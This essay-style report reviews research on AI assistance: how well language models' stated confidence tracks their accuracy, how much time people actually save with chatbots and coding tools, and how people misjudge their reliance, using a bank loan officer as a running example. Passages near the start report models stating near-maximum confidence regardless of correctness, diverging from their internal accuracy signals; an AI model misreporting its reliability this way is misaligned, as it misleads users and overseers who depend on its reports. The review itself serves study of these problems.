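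ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 leading language models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a "calibrated-random" baseline, although their accuracy was reasonable.

A fairly accurate system can have a worse Brier score than someone who guesses but reports her confidence accurately. Someone who guesses among four options and always gives 25% as her confidence scores 0.19. A system that is right 70% of the time but always states 99% scores 0.29 (higher is worse), because each mistake adds almost the largest possible penalty.

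The bank could use old files to correct the system's stated confidence from 99% to 70%, but the officer would then see 70% on every file and learn only the system's average accuracy. Li and Steyvers note that developers can often correct calibration afterwards, but improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked to state their confidence as a percentage, give nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their internal probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better.

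*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. The researchers looked for patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to accuracy and to stated confidence. The accuracy signal was well calibrated but almost unrelated to the stated-confidence signal (a similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap). They then built a method that reads the accuracy signal and adjusts the stated confidence to match it, which substantially reduced calibration errors in every model they evaluated.

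This is a reason to expect better displays, but an officer can't make the adjustment by asking the system to be more honest. The adjustment requires access to the model's internal activity, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The bank would depend on the supplier to build the adjustment in.

Newer and larger models can at least partly rank tasks by how likely the models are to succeed at them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its estimate for each. The researchers removed 13 problems after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its estimates separated the problems it settled from the others with an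 AUC of 0.714.

The figure of 0.714 is clearly better than chance. It could be higher for mixed work, because the model had already left out the problems it predicted it would probably fail, and hopeless problems are easier to tell from easy ones than promising problems are to rank. But 0.714 is below the 0.76 at which people watching coloured dots gained little. Research mathematics is also so different from grading loan applications that the figure for one is a poor guide to the other.

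The bank would therefore have to test its own system on old applications, counting the correct grades at each level of stated confidence. Suppose the system states at least 90% confidence on 300 files and grades 85% of them correctly, and states lower confidence on another 100 and grades 55% correctly. Displaying those two accuracy rates would help an officer who grades 70% of each group correctly. If the system graded about 78% correctly in both groups, its stated confidence would not help the officer decide which files to trust it on, and the bank would do better to show the system's accuracy by type of applicant. An update can change these figures even if the system's average accuracy stays the same.

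## Estimating the time and effort saved

Even if a display shows the loan officer which grades she can trust, the system isn't worth using on a file if getting a grade from it takes as long as grading the file herself. For each file,

*time saved = time to do the task alone − (stating + waiting + reading + checking + correcting)*.

Suppose a user needs 30 minutes to grade a file alone. With the system, she spends 6 minutes entering the figures, 1 minute waiting, 5 minutes reading the system's reasons and 10 minutes checking the grade against the file. One grade in five looks wrong and takes her another 20 minutes, which adds an average of 4 minutes per file. The total is 26 minutes, so she saves 4. If she thinks only of waiting and reading, she will expect to save 24. She could save 18 by not checking, but she would then accept every wrong grade.

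### Short tasks with a chatbot

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared people's expectations with measured times on 24 tasks that take less than five minutes. The tasks included finding a spelling error, explaining how to boil an egg and summarising an article. Half were easy, such as naming one Olympic medallist, and half were harder, such as naming ten.

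One sample of 401 American adults read the tasks without doing them and estimated how long each would take them alone and with help, either from an AI model or from another participant described as highly intelligent. A second sample of 836 people did the tasks while a hidden timer ran. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in a chat window on the same page. They then discarded wrong and careless answers so that people who did a task badly would not be counted as fast.

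People expected AI to save them 68 seconds per task and the intelligent stranger to save them 17. Their estimates for working alone were on average within 3 seconds of the measured times, but tasks done with AI took 58 seconds longer than they had predicted.

People estimated the time they would need for unaided work well on average, but less well for some types of task. They underestimated the time for processing information, such as summarising a text, by 29 seconds, and overestimated the time for writing something by 24 seconds.

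AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no detectable difference on the easy ones. On a logic problem, people with AI took 111 seconds longer than people without it, although the first sample had expected it to save them more than two minutes. GPT-4o tended to give long, hard-to-understand answers to this problem, and participants spent nearly two minutes longer on the answer than on the request.

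But the work felt easier with AI. After each task, participants answered five questions about how demanding, rushed, successful, hard and stressful it had been. On a seven-point scale, their average effort rating was 0.61 points lower with AI. Effort ratings correlated only weakly with the time a task took (0.26), so how hard a task felt was a poor guide to how long it had taken.

### How often people use AI for simple tasks

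The same group ran three further studies with 2,691 participants in total, again using GPT-4o and 24 short tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the predictions of 600 people and the results of 1,001 others who did the tasks alone or with AI.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Measured time | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |
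| Predicted effort (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Reported effort (1 to 7) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance (p = 0.07). On the easy tasks, people with AI took 70 seconds, 10 more than people without it. If easy and harder tasks counted equally in the averages, AI must have saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones, almost the same as in the first experiment.

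In another of the three studies, 498 people did four tasks each and could use the chatbot if they wanted. They used it on 47% of the tasks. People in the prediction sample, who were asked whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, chose AI for 33%. The gap was wider for easy tasks (20% preferred AI, 38% used it) than for harder ones (46% and 57%). Almost nobody said they would want AI to work out which day comes two days after Monday, but 21% of the people who had to answer that question used it.

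Yu and colleagues conclude that people believe they use AI less than they actually do. They compared what one group said about its own use with what a different group did. No one was asked to estimate how often other people use AI or to look back on their own use. Stated preferences also differ somewhat from predictions, since someone may prefer to do sums in her head but know that she will use a chatbot if one is on the screen. The researchers counted a single request as use, even if the participant only wanted to check an answer she already had. The result shows that people's stated preferences are a poor guide to how often people will use AI when it is at hand, but it is weaker evidence that individuals misjudge themselves.

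The third study, with 592 people, tested whether experience makes people use AI more sensibly. Some participants first had to do two tasks with AI, others did two tasks alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The control group used it about as often as those who had started alone, so the early use of AI must have raised the rate.

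People who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues see a risk of a feedback loop, in which using AI strengthens the belief that it saves time and that belief leads to more use. But they asked about this belief only after the last two tasks, so some participants may have been justifying a choice they had just made. Others may have kept doing what they were already doing, like the participant who explained that he was "already using the chatbot".

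### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI saves programmers time on work that takes hours. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, in large software projects they had contributed to for about five years. The programmers listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided, mostly by a simulated coin toss, whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The programmers used tools available from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

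The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, they still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI would make. If they had known, they could have avoided the loss, because they were free not to use AI on the tasks that allowed it.

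Screen recordings of some of the tasks show that, when AI was available, programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, or some 15 of the 119 minutes. They also spent time writing requests. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions, so the time they spent on requesting, waiting and reading often produced nothing they could use. AI seemed to slow them down most on the kinds of task they knew best.

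METR began a repeat of the trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the others (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

The true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other people refused to take part for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR therefore calls the data unreliable, but thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

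Even a much larger saving would not show whether people estimate it correctly. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimates a time saving of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If this difference is real, the programmers could partly tell where AI would help.

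People can also underestimate the saving. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial in which programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Becker and colleagues report that programmers with the assistant were 56% faster. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), those programmers estimated their gain at only about 35%. In the two trials, people estimated after the work that they had gained 20% and 35%, while the measured effects were a loss of 19% and a gain of 56%. Programmers may assume that AI generally saves a quarter or a third of their time and adjust that figure too little to the task, though two trials are too few to establish this.

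### Felt effort or forgotten steps

Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. Writing a request and waiting for the answer feels easy, so the task doesn't seem long. In both of their papers, people who dislike thinking expected AI to save more time, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, people may picture the answer appearing on the screen and forget the work before and after it.

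The predictions fit the second explanation better. In the first experiment, GPT-4o took about 3 seconds to produce an answer. In the larger one, people spent 49 seconds writing their requests and 38 seconds dealing with the answers. People had predicted 43 seconds for the whole task, which is less than the time spent on the requests alone. Part of those 49 seconds was probably spent reading the task, which people working alone also had to do, but forgetting to count either step would produce an error of about the size observed.

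People overestimated the effort of working alone but not the time, and they underestimated the time with AI but not the effort. If they judged time by effort, their errors about both should have been similar. The people who made the predictions also hadn't done the tasks, so they could only imagine how the work would feel.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey of engineers, gives another reason to doubt that people infer saved time from saved effort. Of the technical staff who used coding agents, 51% said the agents had lowered their mental load and 31% said the agents had raised it. These ratings were almost unrelated to the hours people thought they had saved (a correlation of 0.11). However, the question was about the load of working with agents in general, and one respondent said that he got more done but his brain got much more tired.

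Felt effort may affect estimates of time saved more after the work than before it. Someone who has forgotten that requests take time to write should remember after writing a few, but the programmers still believed AI saved them time after many hours of using it. Some told Becker and colleagues that working with AI felt like less effort, although another noticed no difference. The programmers may also have revised their estimate of the saving too slowly, since it fell only from 24% to 20%. They did each task either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

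Yu and colleagues asked only for total times. A simple experiment could help separate the explanations by asking people to estimate how long they would spend on the request, the answer and any corrections before they estimate the total. If they had merely forgotten these steps, their totals should be closer to the measured times.

### Easier but not faster

A person who uses AI for an easy task takes about 10 seconds longer but usually finds the work less tiring. She may reasonably accept the delay, since ten such tasks a day would add less than two minutes. She may also want a second opinion. In the larger experiment, the researchers discarded as wrong or poor 4.7% of the answers from people who worked alone, compared with 2.3% from people who used AI.

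Her choice is a mistake if she uses AI to save time and would work alone if she knew how long each way takes. This probably applies to many of the participants. When Yu and colleagues asked people in the third study to explain their choices, both those who had used AI and those who had not often said their way was faster. On these easy tasks, those who chose AI took 7 seconds longer on average. They also reported slightly more effort, perhaps because people turned to AI when they found a task hard, so it isn't certain that AI made the tasks easier for them.

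The programmers' behaviour is harder to judge. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief about speed was the only reason. A programmer who takes 119 minutes instead of 100 but finishes less tired may have chosen well. But if he promised a customer the result in 76 minutes, his wrong estimate does harm even if his choice was right. His employer may also value the 19 minutes more than his comfort.

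### Where the saving is real

The larger experiment had about 84 people per task in each condition, enough to show large differences between tasks.

| Task | People with AI were |
|---|---|
| Write a five-sentence product review | 89 s faster |
| Rewrite a rambling paragraph | 81 s faster |
| Give five other words for "enjoy" | 57 s faster |
| Summarise 200 words in one sentence | 37 s faster |
| Add seven numbers | 31 s faster |
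| Name one Olympic medallist | 31 s slower |
| Name the colour that white and black make | 35 s slower |
| Name the colour that six given colours make | 41 s slower |

AI saved time when people would have needed a long time to produce the answer but could state the task and read the result quickly. It slowed them down when the answer was only a word or two, because making the request took longer than doing the work. A straight line through the averages for easy and harder tasks gives a break-even point of about 80 seconds of unaided work. This is a rough figure for one chat window and one model. Whether AI saves time depends on more than the length of the task. It slowed people down by 22 seconds on a long moral dilemma, for which they had to decide what they thought as well as write it down.

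How much time AI saves programmers seems to depend on how familiar they are with the work. One participant in the early 2025 trial estimated that a task would have taken him three more hours without AI, because he had never used the software feature it required. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large savings on new, small projects and on code that the programmer doesn't know.

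Newer systems can do much longer tasks, so the possible savings are larger. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation, which others at METR disagree with, assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

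The time saved also depends on what the person would have done without the system. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly recruited through professional contacts and online, how AI had changed their work. The median worker claimed to do tasks three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much the value of their work had increased were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that people now do many tasks that they would previously have left undone. If a loan officer would never have spent three hours drawing a chart herself, she doesn't save that time by having the system draw it in ten minutes.

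METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They knew about the gap between participants' estimates and the measured results in the earlier trial, which may have made their own estimates more realistic. But that knowledge may also have made them too pessimistic, or their work may have been less suited to AI.

A bank can save more time by shortening the steps that take longest. In the example at the start, connecting the system to the loan files would save the officer 6 minutes of typing and raise the total saving from 4 minutes to 10. A faster model could save her only the one minute she spends waiting. Checking takes 10 minutes, so a reliable confidence display that let her check only one file in four would save another 7.5 minutes per file on average.

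To find out how much time the system saves, the bank could toss a coin for each file to decide whether the officer grades it with or without the system, and record how long she takes. Even with 246 tasks, METR could only narrow the effect to between 2% and 39%, so the bank should pool the results of many officers. The officers would also have to include the files they least want to grade alone, because the system may save the most time on those.

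## Noticing how much one has relied on the system

When a bank decides by coin toss which files an officer grades with the system, it knows how much help she had. In ordinary work, she has to judge this herself. When she sees the system's grade and agrees with it, she can't tell whether she would have reached the same grade alone. She may also misjudge how often she uses the system, like the students who were given invented memory scores and thought they had relied more on looking back at the pattern.

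### Whose work it was

People also forget which parts of the work the system did. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zindulka and others in which people produced and developed ideas with and without AI. A week later, participants were worse at remembering whether an idea had come from them or from the AI, especially when both had worked on it.

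Such confusion can distort the next decision about whether to use the system. Suppose the loan officer accepts the system's grades for 40 self-employed applicants. The system gets 30 right, and she would have got 18 right alone. If she remembers the 30 correct grades as her own, she will think she is as good as the system and see little reason to wait for it when it is slow. When she grades such applicants alone instead, she will get 12 fewer right in every 40.

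She can also blame herself for the system's mistakes. If she accepts its grades for 60 salaried applicants, 12 will be wrong, compared with six if she had graded them herself. If she thinks she would have made all 12 mistakes anyway, she has no reason to stop accepting its grades. The chess players who blamed themselves for an AI system's bad advice kept relying on it for a similar reason.

*Harder Than You Think*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, describes eight experiments on how well people distinguish their own ability from outside help. The 2,440 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, did tasks that tested factual knowledge, memory for particular events or problem-solving. Help tended to make people overconfident because they did not notice how much they had relied on it. They judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose it.

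A likely reason is that a delay gives people time to try the task and notice that they are stuck. Someone who sees the answer at once never finds out whether she would have thought of it. Having to ask for help may instead make the help easier to notice and remember. If these explanations are right, a bank makes it hard for an officer to judge her own ability when it displays the system's grade as soon as she opens a file. She would learn more if she saw the grade only after entering her own, but the system would then save her little time.

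People sometimes credit the system with work they did themselves. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people overestimated how much a sham AI system had helped them. An officer who makes this mistake may hand the system cases that she grades well herself.

### Judging a score achieved with AI

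Fernandes and colleagues also measured how well people judge the results they get with a language model. In their first study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic questions like those in the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) was open beside the questions, and participants had to send it at least one request before answering each question.

The participants with ChatGPT got 13.0 questions right on average, but thought they had got 16.5 right. In an earlier study by Jansen and others, 3,543 people without AI got 9.5 right on the same questions. Both the gain from AI and the overestimate were therefore about three and a half questions, though Fernandes and colleagues describe them as a gain of three points and an overestimate of four.

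Many participants hardly checked ChatGPT's answers. The researchers classed 59% of them as relying heavily on it, based on participants' own descriptions of how they had worked. These people often pasted in the question and accepted the answer. Nobody scored above 16, although about 11 of the 246 participants would have if each answer had independently had a 65% chance of being right. ChatGPT probably got some of the same questions wrong each time, and its users rarely corrected all of those errors.

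Thirty-one participants described ChatGPT as a partner and used phrases such as "we did this". They estimated their score at 18.2, while those who relied on it heavily estimated theirs at 16.8. Both groups scored about 13. People who see the work as shared may be especially overconfident about the result, but the researchers sorted participants into these groups afterwards, and the smaller group may differ in other ways.

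### Overrating the system or oneself

A person can overestimate a joint score because she overrates the system, herself or both. If she takes some answers from the system and works out the rest alone, then

*overestimate of the joint score = share taken from the system × overestimate of the system's score + share answered alone × overestimate of one's own score*,

where each score is for the full set of questions. The participants in the first study also estimated how many of the 20 questions they would get right alone and how many ChatGPT would get right alone. They gave these estimates before and after the task.

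| Who answers | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (earlier study) |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |

After the task, people overrated ChatGPT by 4.1 questions and themselves by 2.1. Their three estimates are consistent if they thought about 80% of their answers had come from ChatGPT. Weighting the two overestimates by those shares gives 0.80 × 4.1 + 0.20 × 2.1 = 3.7, close to the actual overestimate of 3.5. On this calculation, almost 90% of the error came from overrating ChatGPT.

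The calculation is rough because it assumes that these participants would have scored 9.5 without help and that the questions they answered alone were no easier than the others. Some people must also have given impossible estimates above 20 for ChatGPT, since the estimates vary more than they could if none exceeded 20. But the average was also about 18 in two groups whose answers show no sign of this.

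People also did not take credit for ChatGPT's work when judging their own ability. Their estimates of how they would do alone were the same before and after the task, while their opinion of ChatGPT rose. This differs from what *Harder Than You Think* would lead one to expect, perhaps because participants had to send a request for every question, which made the help hard to overlook. Staff at a bank whose system fills in grades automatically might be more confused about whose work it was.

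An officer who overrates the system will hand over too much next time, whereas one who overrates herself may stop using it. To find out which belief is wrong, a bank that asks its officers how well they did with the system should also ask how well they think they and the system would each have done alone.

### Whether AI makes people more overconfident

Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 more people for a second study. Half answered the questions with ChatGPT and half without it. To encourage careful estimates, they promised a bonus to people who judged their own scores accurately, but later paid everyone the full 50 pence.

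| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 207 | 245 |
| Actual score | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Estimated score | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| AUC of confidence ratings | 0.61 | 0.62 |

AI raised people's scores by more than three questions, but it didn't clearly change how much they overestimated their scores or how well they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The payment didn't remove the overestimate, either with or without AI.

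The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI but only five from the group with AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the remaining groups may differ in how carefully they worked. The scale also ends at 20, which left people with AI less room to overestimate. But the researchers used a statistical model that allows for this limit and still found no clear difference in bias. In the first study, they had used the same model and found about twice as much bias with AI as in Jansen's sample, whose members had taken the test at another time and under other conditions.

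People who used AI did overestimate their performance, but the better-matched comparison suggests that AI use was probably not the cause. It therefore gives little support to the headline *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from a news item by HIIT, a Finnish research institute.

HIIT also quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". In both studies, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlations were only 0.21 and 0.20. With correlations that small, someone who claimed knowledge one standard deviation above average would overestimate her score by about 0.8 of a question more than the average person. Two other parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and on using it in practice, had weaker links to overestimation, and most of these links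 could be due to chance.

The finding suggests that people who claim technical knowledge judge their test scores no better than others do. It doesn't show that a course on AI would make people overconfident, because the questionnaire asked people to rate their own knowledge. Someone who overrates her knowledge of AI may also overrate her test score, even if neither opinion causes the other.

### The dispute about the Dunning-Kruger effect

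Fernandes and colleagues report that AI eliminated the Dunning-Kruger effect. At first sight, the scores in their first study show the opposite.

| Actual score | People | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 14 (average 10.8) | 110 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 22 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

The lowest scorers overestimated themselves most, as they did in the second study. The researchers point out that a table like this would show the same pattern if everyone simply overestimated themselves. They therefore base their claim on a model that separates general overestimation from "noise", a measure of how poorly people's estimates follow their skill. A noise value of 1 means that the estimates lose no information about skill. Noise was 1.78 without AI and 1.01 with it in the first study, and 1.53 and 1.13 in the second. Only the values without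 AI were clearly above 1.

This shows a different relationship between estimates and scores, but not that less skilled people became better at judging themselves. The model's measure of skill is based on people's scores, which depend largely on ChatGPT when they use AI. More than half of the participants in the first study scored 14, 15 or 16, so a single question often separated one group in the table from the next. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled at the task and left them equally unaware of how they had done.

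*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) criticises the popular claim that AI simply strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect. Koch argues that AI separates four things that usually go together: the quality of someone's work, their understanding, their opinion of themselves and the accuracy of that opinion. A novice who submits an expert-looking report may judge her own ability by it.

Koch reviews existing research and does not test this idea. The results from participants who used ChatGPT don't clearly support it, since those participants did not raise their estimates of what they could do alone. But he also describes an experiment by Li and others in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed. It stayed higher after they stopped using a confident system, and immediate feedback on their answers only partly reduced the effect. The confidence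 a system expresses may therefore influence people's self-confidence even when they know which answers came from the system.

### Help with memory and help with judgement

Whether people become overconfident or underconfident may depend on what they offload. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for memory and judgement. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among participants without support. Those who offloaded judgement were overconfident, and those who offloaded both memory and judgement were underconfident.

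A system might support the loan officer's memory by listing the relevant facts from the file, and her judgement by suggesting a grade. One possible explanation is that someone who gathers the facts herself feels the decision is hers even when the system makes it. If the system also supplies the facts, she may feel she has contributed little and doubt the result.

A change in accuracy alone could also explain the change of direction, because bias can change even if confidence stays the same. The invented figures below show how.

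| Help the officer receives | Average confidence | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Suggested grade | 80% | 74% | +6 points |
| Facts and suggested grade | 80% | 88% | −8 points |

In this example, the officer feels equally sure with either kind of help, but she becomes underconfident when given the facts because they improve her decisions more than she realises. A bank would need both numbers to choose a remedy. It could show the officer in the last row her true results, but telling her to be more careful would make her underconfidence worse.

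Cheatle and Banks point out that underconfidence is a known cause of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. An officer who underrates how well she does with full support may therefore leave more of the decision to the system, even in cases where she could have corrected it. An officer who becomes overconfident when given a suggested grade may not look for the system's mistakes.

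### Confidence before and after advice

The event planners who worked with GPT-4 rated their confidence before and after each plan. When they could choose whether to ask for GPT-4's plan, Colombatto and colleagues found that those who declined it gained more confidence in themselves, while those who asked for it gained more confidence in GPT-4. Most people seem to have credited whichever had done the work, themselves or GPT-4. Because people chose whether to ask, this comparison doesn't show how advice affects confidence.

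The evidence is weak for the rise in self-confidence that Colombatto and colleagues reported after randomly assigning people to receive GPT-4's plans as advice. Among people with average confidence beforehand, self-confidence afterwards was the same with and without advice (p = 0.999). The researchers based their conclusion instead on a weaker relationship between confidence before and after the task among people who received advice (p = 0.042).

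Compared with planning alone, receiving advice slightly raised the self-confidence of people who began with little and slightly lowered it for similar people who began with a lot. On average, advice did not make people more sure of themselves, but their confidence in GPT-4 clearly rose. As with the logic questions, people who received help mainly credited the system.

The question was somewhat ambiguous. After each event, participants rated how confident they had been "in planning this event". A person who had copied most of GPT-4's plan might have rated the plan she submitted or her own skill at planning. People whose plans were more similar to GPT-4's reported slightly more self-confidence afterwards, which could reflect confidence in either.

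When Colombatto and colleagues assigned advice at random, it did not significantly change how well people's self-confidence matched the completeness of their plans. The researchers had suspected at first that advice makes people worse at judging their own performance. When people could choose whether to get advice, the more confident of those who asked for it wrote less complete plans. But this may be entirely because confident people copied less of GPT-4's detailed plan.

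There is better evidence that people fail to notice the system's errors. In the experiment that gave participants a choice, 30% of the plans written without advice included the step that the researchers had removed from GPT-4's plan, compared with 15% of the plans written with advice. The gap was smaller when participants were randomly assigned. Someone who doesn't notice a missing step has no reason to blame the system or herself, and may ask for help again next time.

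### Telling people how they have used the assistant

If people don't notice how much they offload, a system can keep a record and show it to them. *Designing Against Deskilling* describes an August 2026 test of this idea with 704 people in the United Kingdom. Participants practised on ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without help. One group practised alone, while the other four could ask an assistant built on the language model GPT-OSS-120B. The assistant gave hints by default and the complete answer only when explicitly asked.

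After each practice problem, two of these groups received a short message that described how the person had used the assistant, explained what this meant for her practice, and suggested something to notice about her understanding on the next problems. The message gave no advice on how much help to request. Two groups, one of which also received the messages, earned points for correct answers. A person earned ten points if she had used no help or only hints, five if she had asked for an intermediate result, and one if she had asked for the complete answer.

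| Practice | Problems on which people asked for the answer | Right answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points scheme | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Over nine practice problems, people with feedback asked for about 1.0 complete answers on average, and people without it for about 1.5. Those with feedback also got about 0.3 more of the six test questions right. The points scheme reduced how often people consulted the assistant but did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test results.

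The effects of feedback were significant in the planned one-sided tests, which look only for a change in the expected direction. Neither would quite have reached significance in conventional two-sided tests. People who practised with feedback did about as well in the test as those who had no assistant, so the feedback may have prevented some loss of practice without making the assistant a better way to learn than practising without it.

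Feedback seems to have interrupted a habit of asking for complete answers. About 38% of the people who received only feedback asked for a complete answer at least once, compared with 39% of those who had the assistant without feedback or points. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for those without it.

It did not significantly change how well people judged themselves, either when they predicted their test scores or when they had to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. With only six questions per person, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement.

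These measures concern people's ability to do fractions, not their awareness of how much they had relied on the assistant. The researchers did not ask participants to estimate how many answers they had requested, so it isn't known whether feedback corrected a mistaken belief. People may have already known that they had asked for answers, and changed their behaviour because the message reminded them that they were missing practice or because they felt watched.

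An experiment could separate these explanations by showing one group only a count of its requests and another group only the warning about lost practice. If people misjudge their reliance, those who underestimate it most should change their behaviour most when they see the count. A loan officer who already knows that she accepts nearly every grade would need help other than a count.

### Prompts to plan before asking

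Another approach is to make people think before they give work to the system. Kewenig and colleagues had 297 people use GPT-5.3, an OpenAI model from 2026, to write two workplace briefs, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work for a company. For the first brief, about half of the participants used an interface that prompted them for the message, the intended reader and the desired result, and then for the structure and the points to consider, before it produced a draft. Nobody had these prompts for the second brief.

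The prompts improved the first brief by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and the people who had used them wrote a second brief that scored 0.07 points higher. These improvements are small, and another language model scored the briefs, although Kewenig and colleagues compared some of its scores with human ratings. People with the prompts spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, but both groups spent about 11 minutes on the second.

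Participants who had used the prompts also wrote clearer requests on the second brief and seemed to remember the topics better three days later. The memory result is less certain because only 159 people returned for that test.

People who used the prompts wrote better briefs, but they found the work more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful. They could not measure the benefit directly because they never saw what they would have written without the prompts. If they judged the AI's help by how easy the work felt, they may have underestimated how much it helped. How easy work feels may also mislead people about how much time AI saves them.

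The prompts asked about the goals and structure of the brief, not how much of it came from the AI. Kewenig and colleagues did not measure whether people judged their own ability or reliance more accurately. Their results support planning as a way to produce better work, and perhaps to remember more of it, but don't show that it makes people more aware of what they have offloaded. HIIT quotes Daniela Fernandes's suggestion that an AI system should ask users to explain their reasoning. This comes closer to testing what they understand, but neither of her studies tried it.

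A bank could address officers' awareness of their reliance more directly with records it already has. At the end of each month, an officer would estimate what share of the system's grades she had accepted unchanged, then see the actual share. The actual share alone can't show whether she relied on the system too much, because accepting every grade is right if she can't improve on any of them. She would also need to know how well she grades without help.

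To find out, the bank could hide the system's grade on one file in ten until she had entered her own. If the system normally saves her four minutes a file, this would add about 24 seconds per file on average. After 400 files, she would have 40 unaided grades to compare with the system's once the outcomes were known. Forty grades are too few to detect an error of five percentage points in her estimate of her own accuracy, but they are probably enough to detect an error of 30 points, such as believing she grades 75% of the self-employed correctly when she gets only 45% right.
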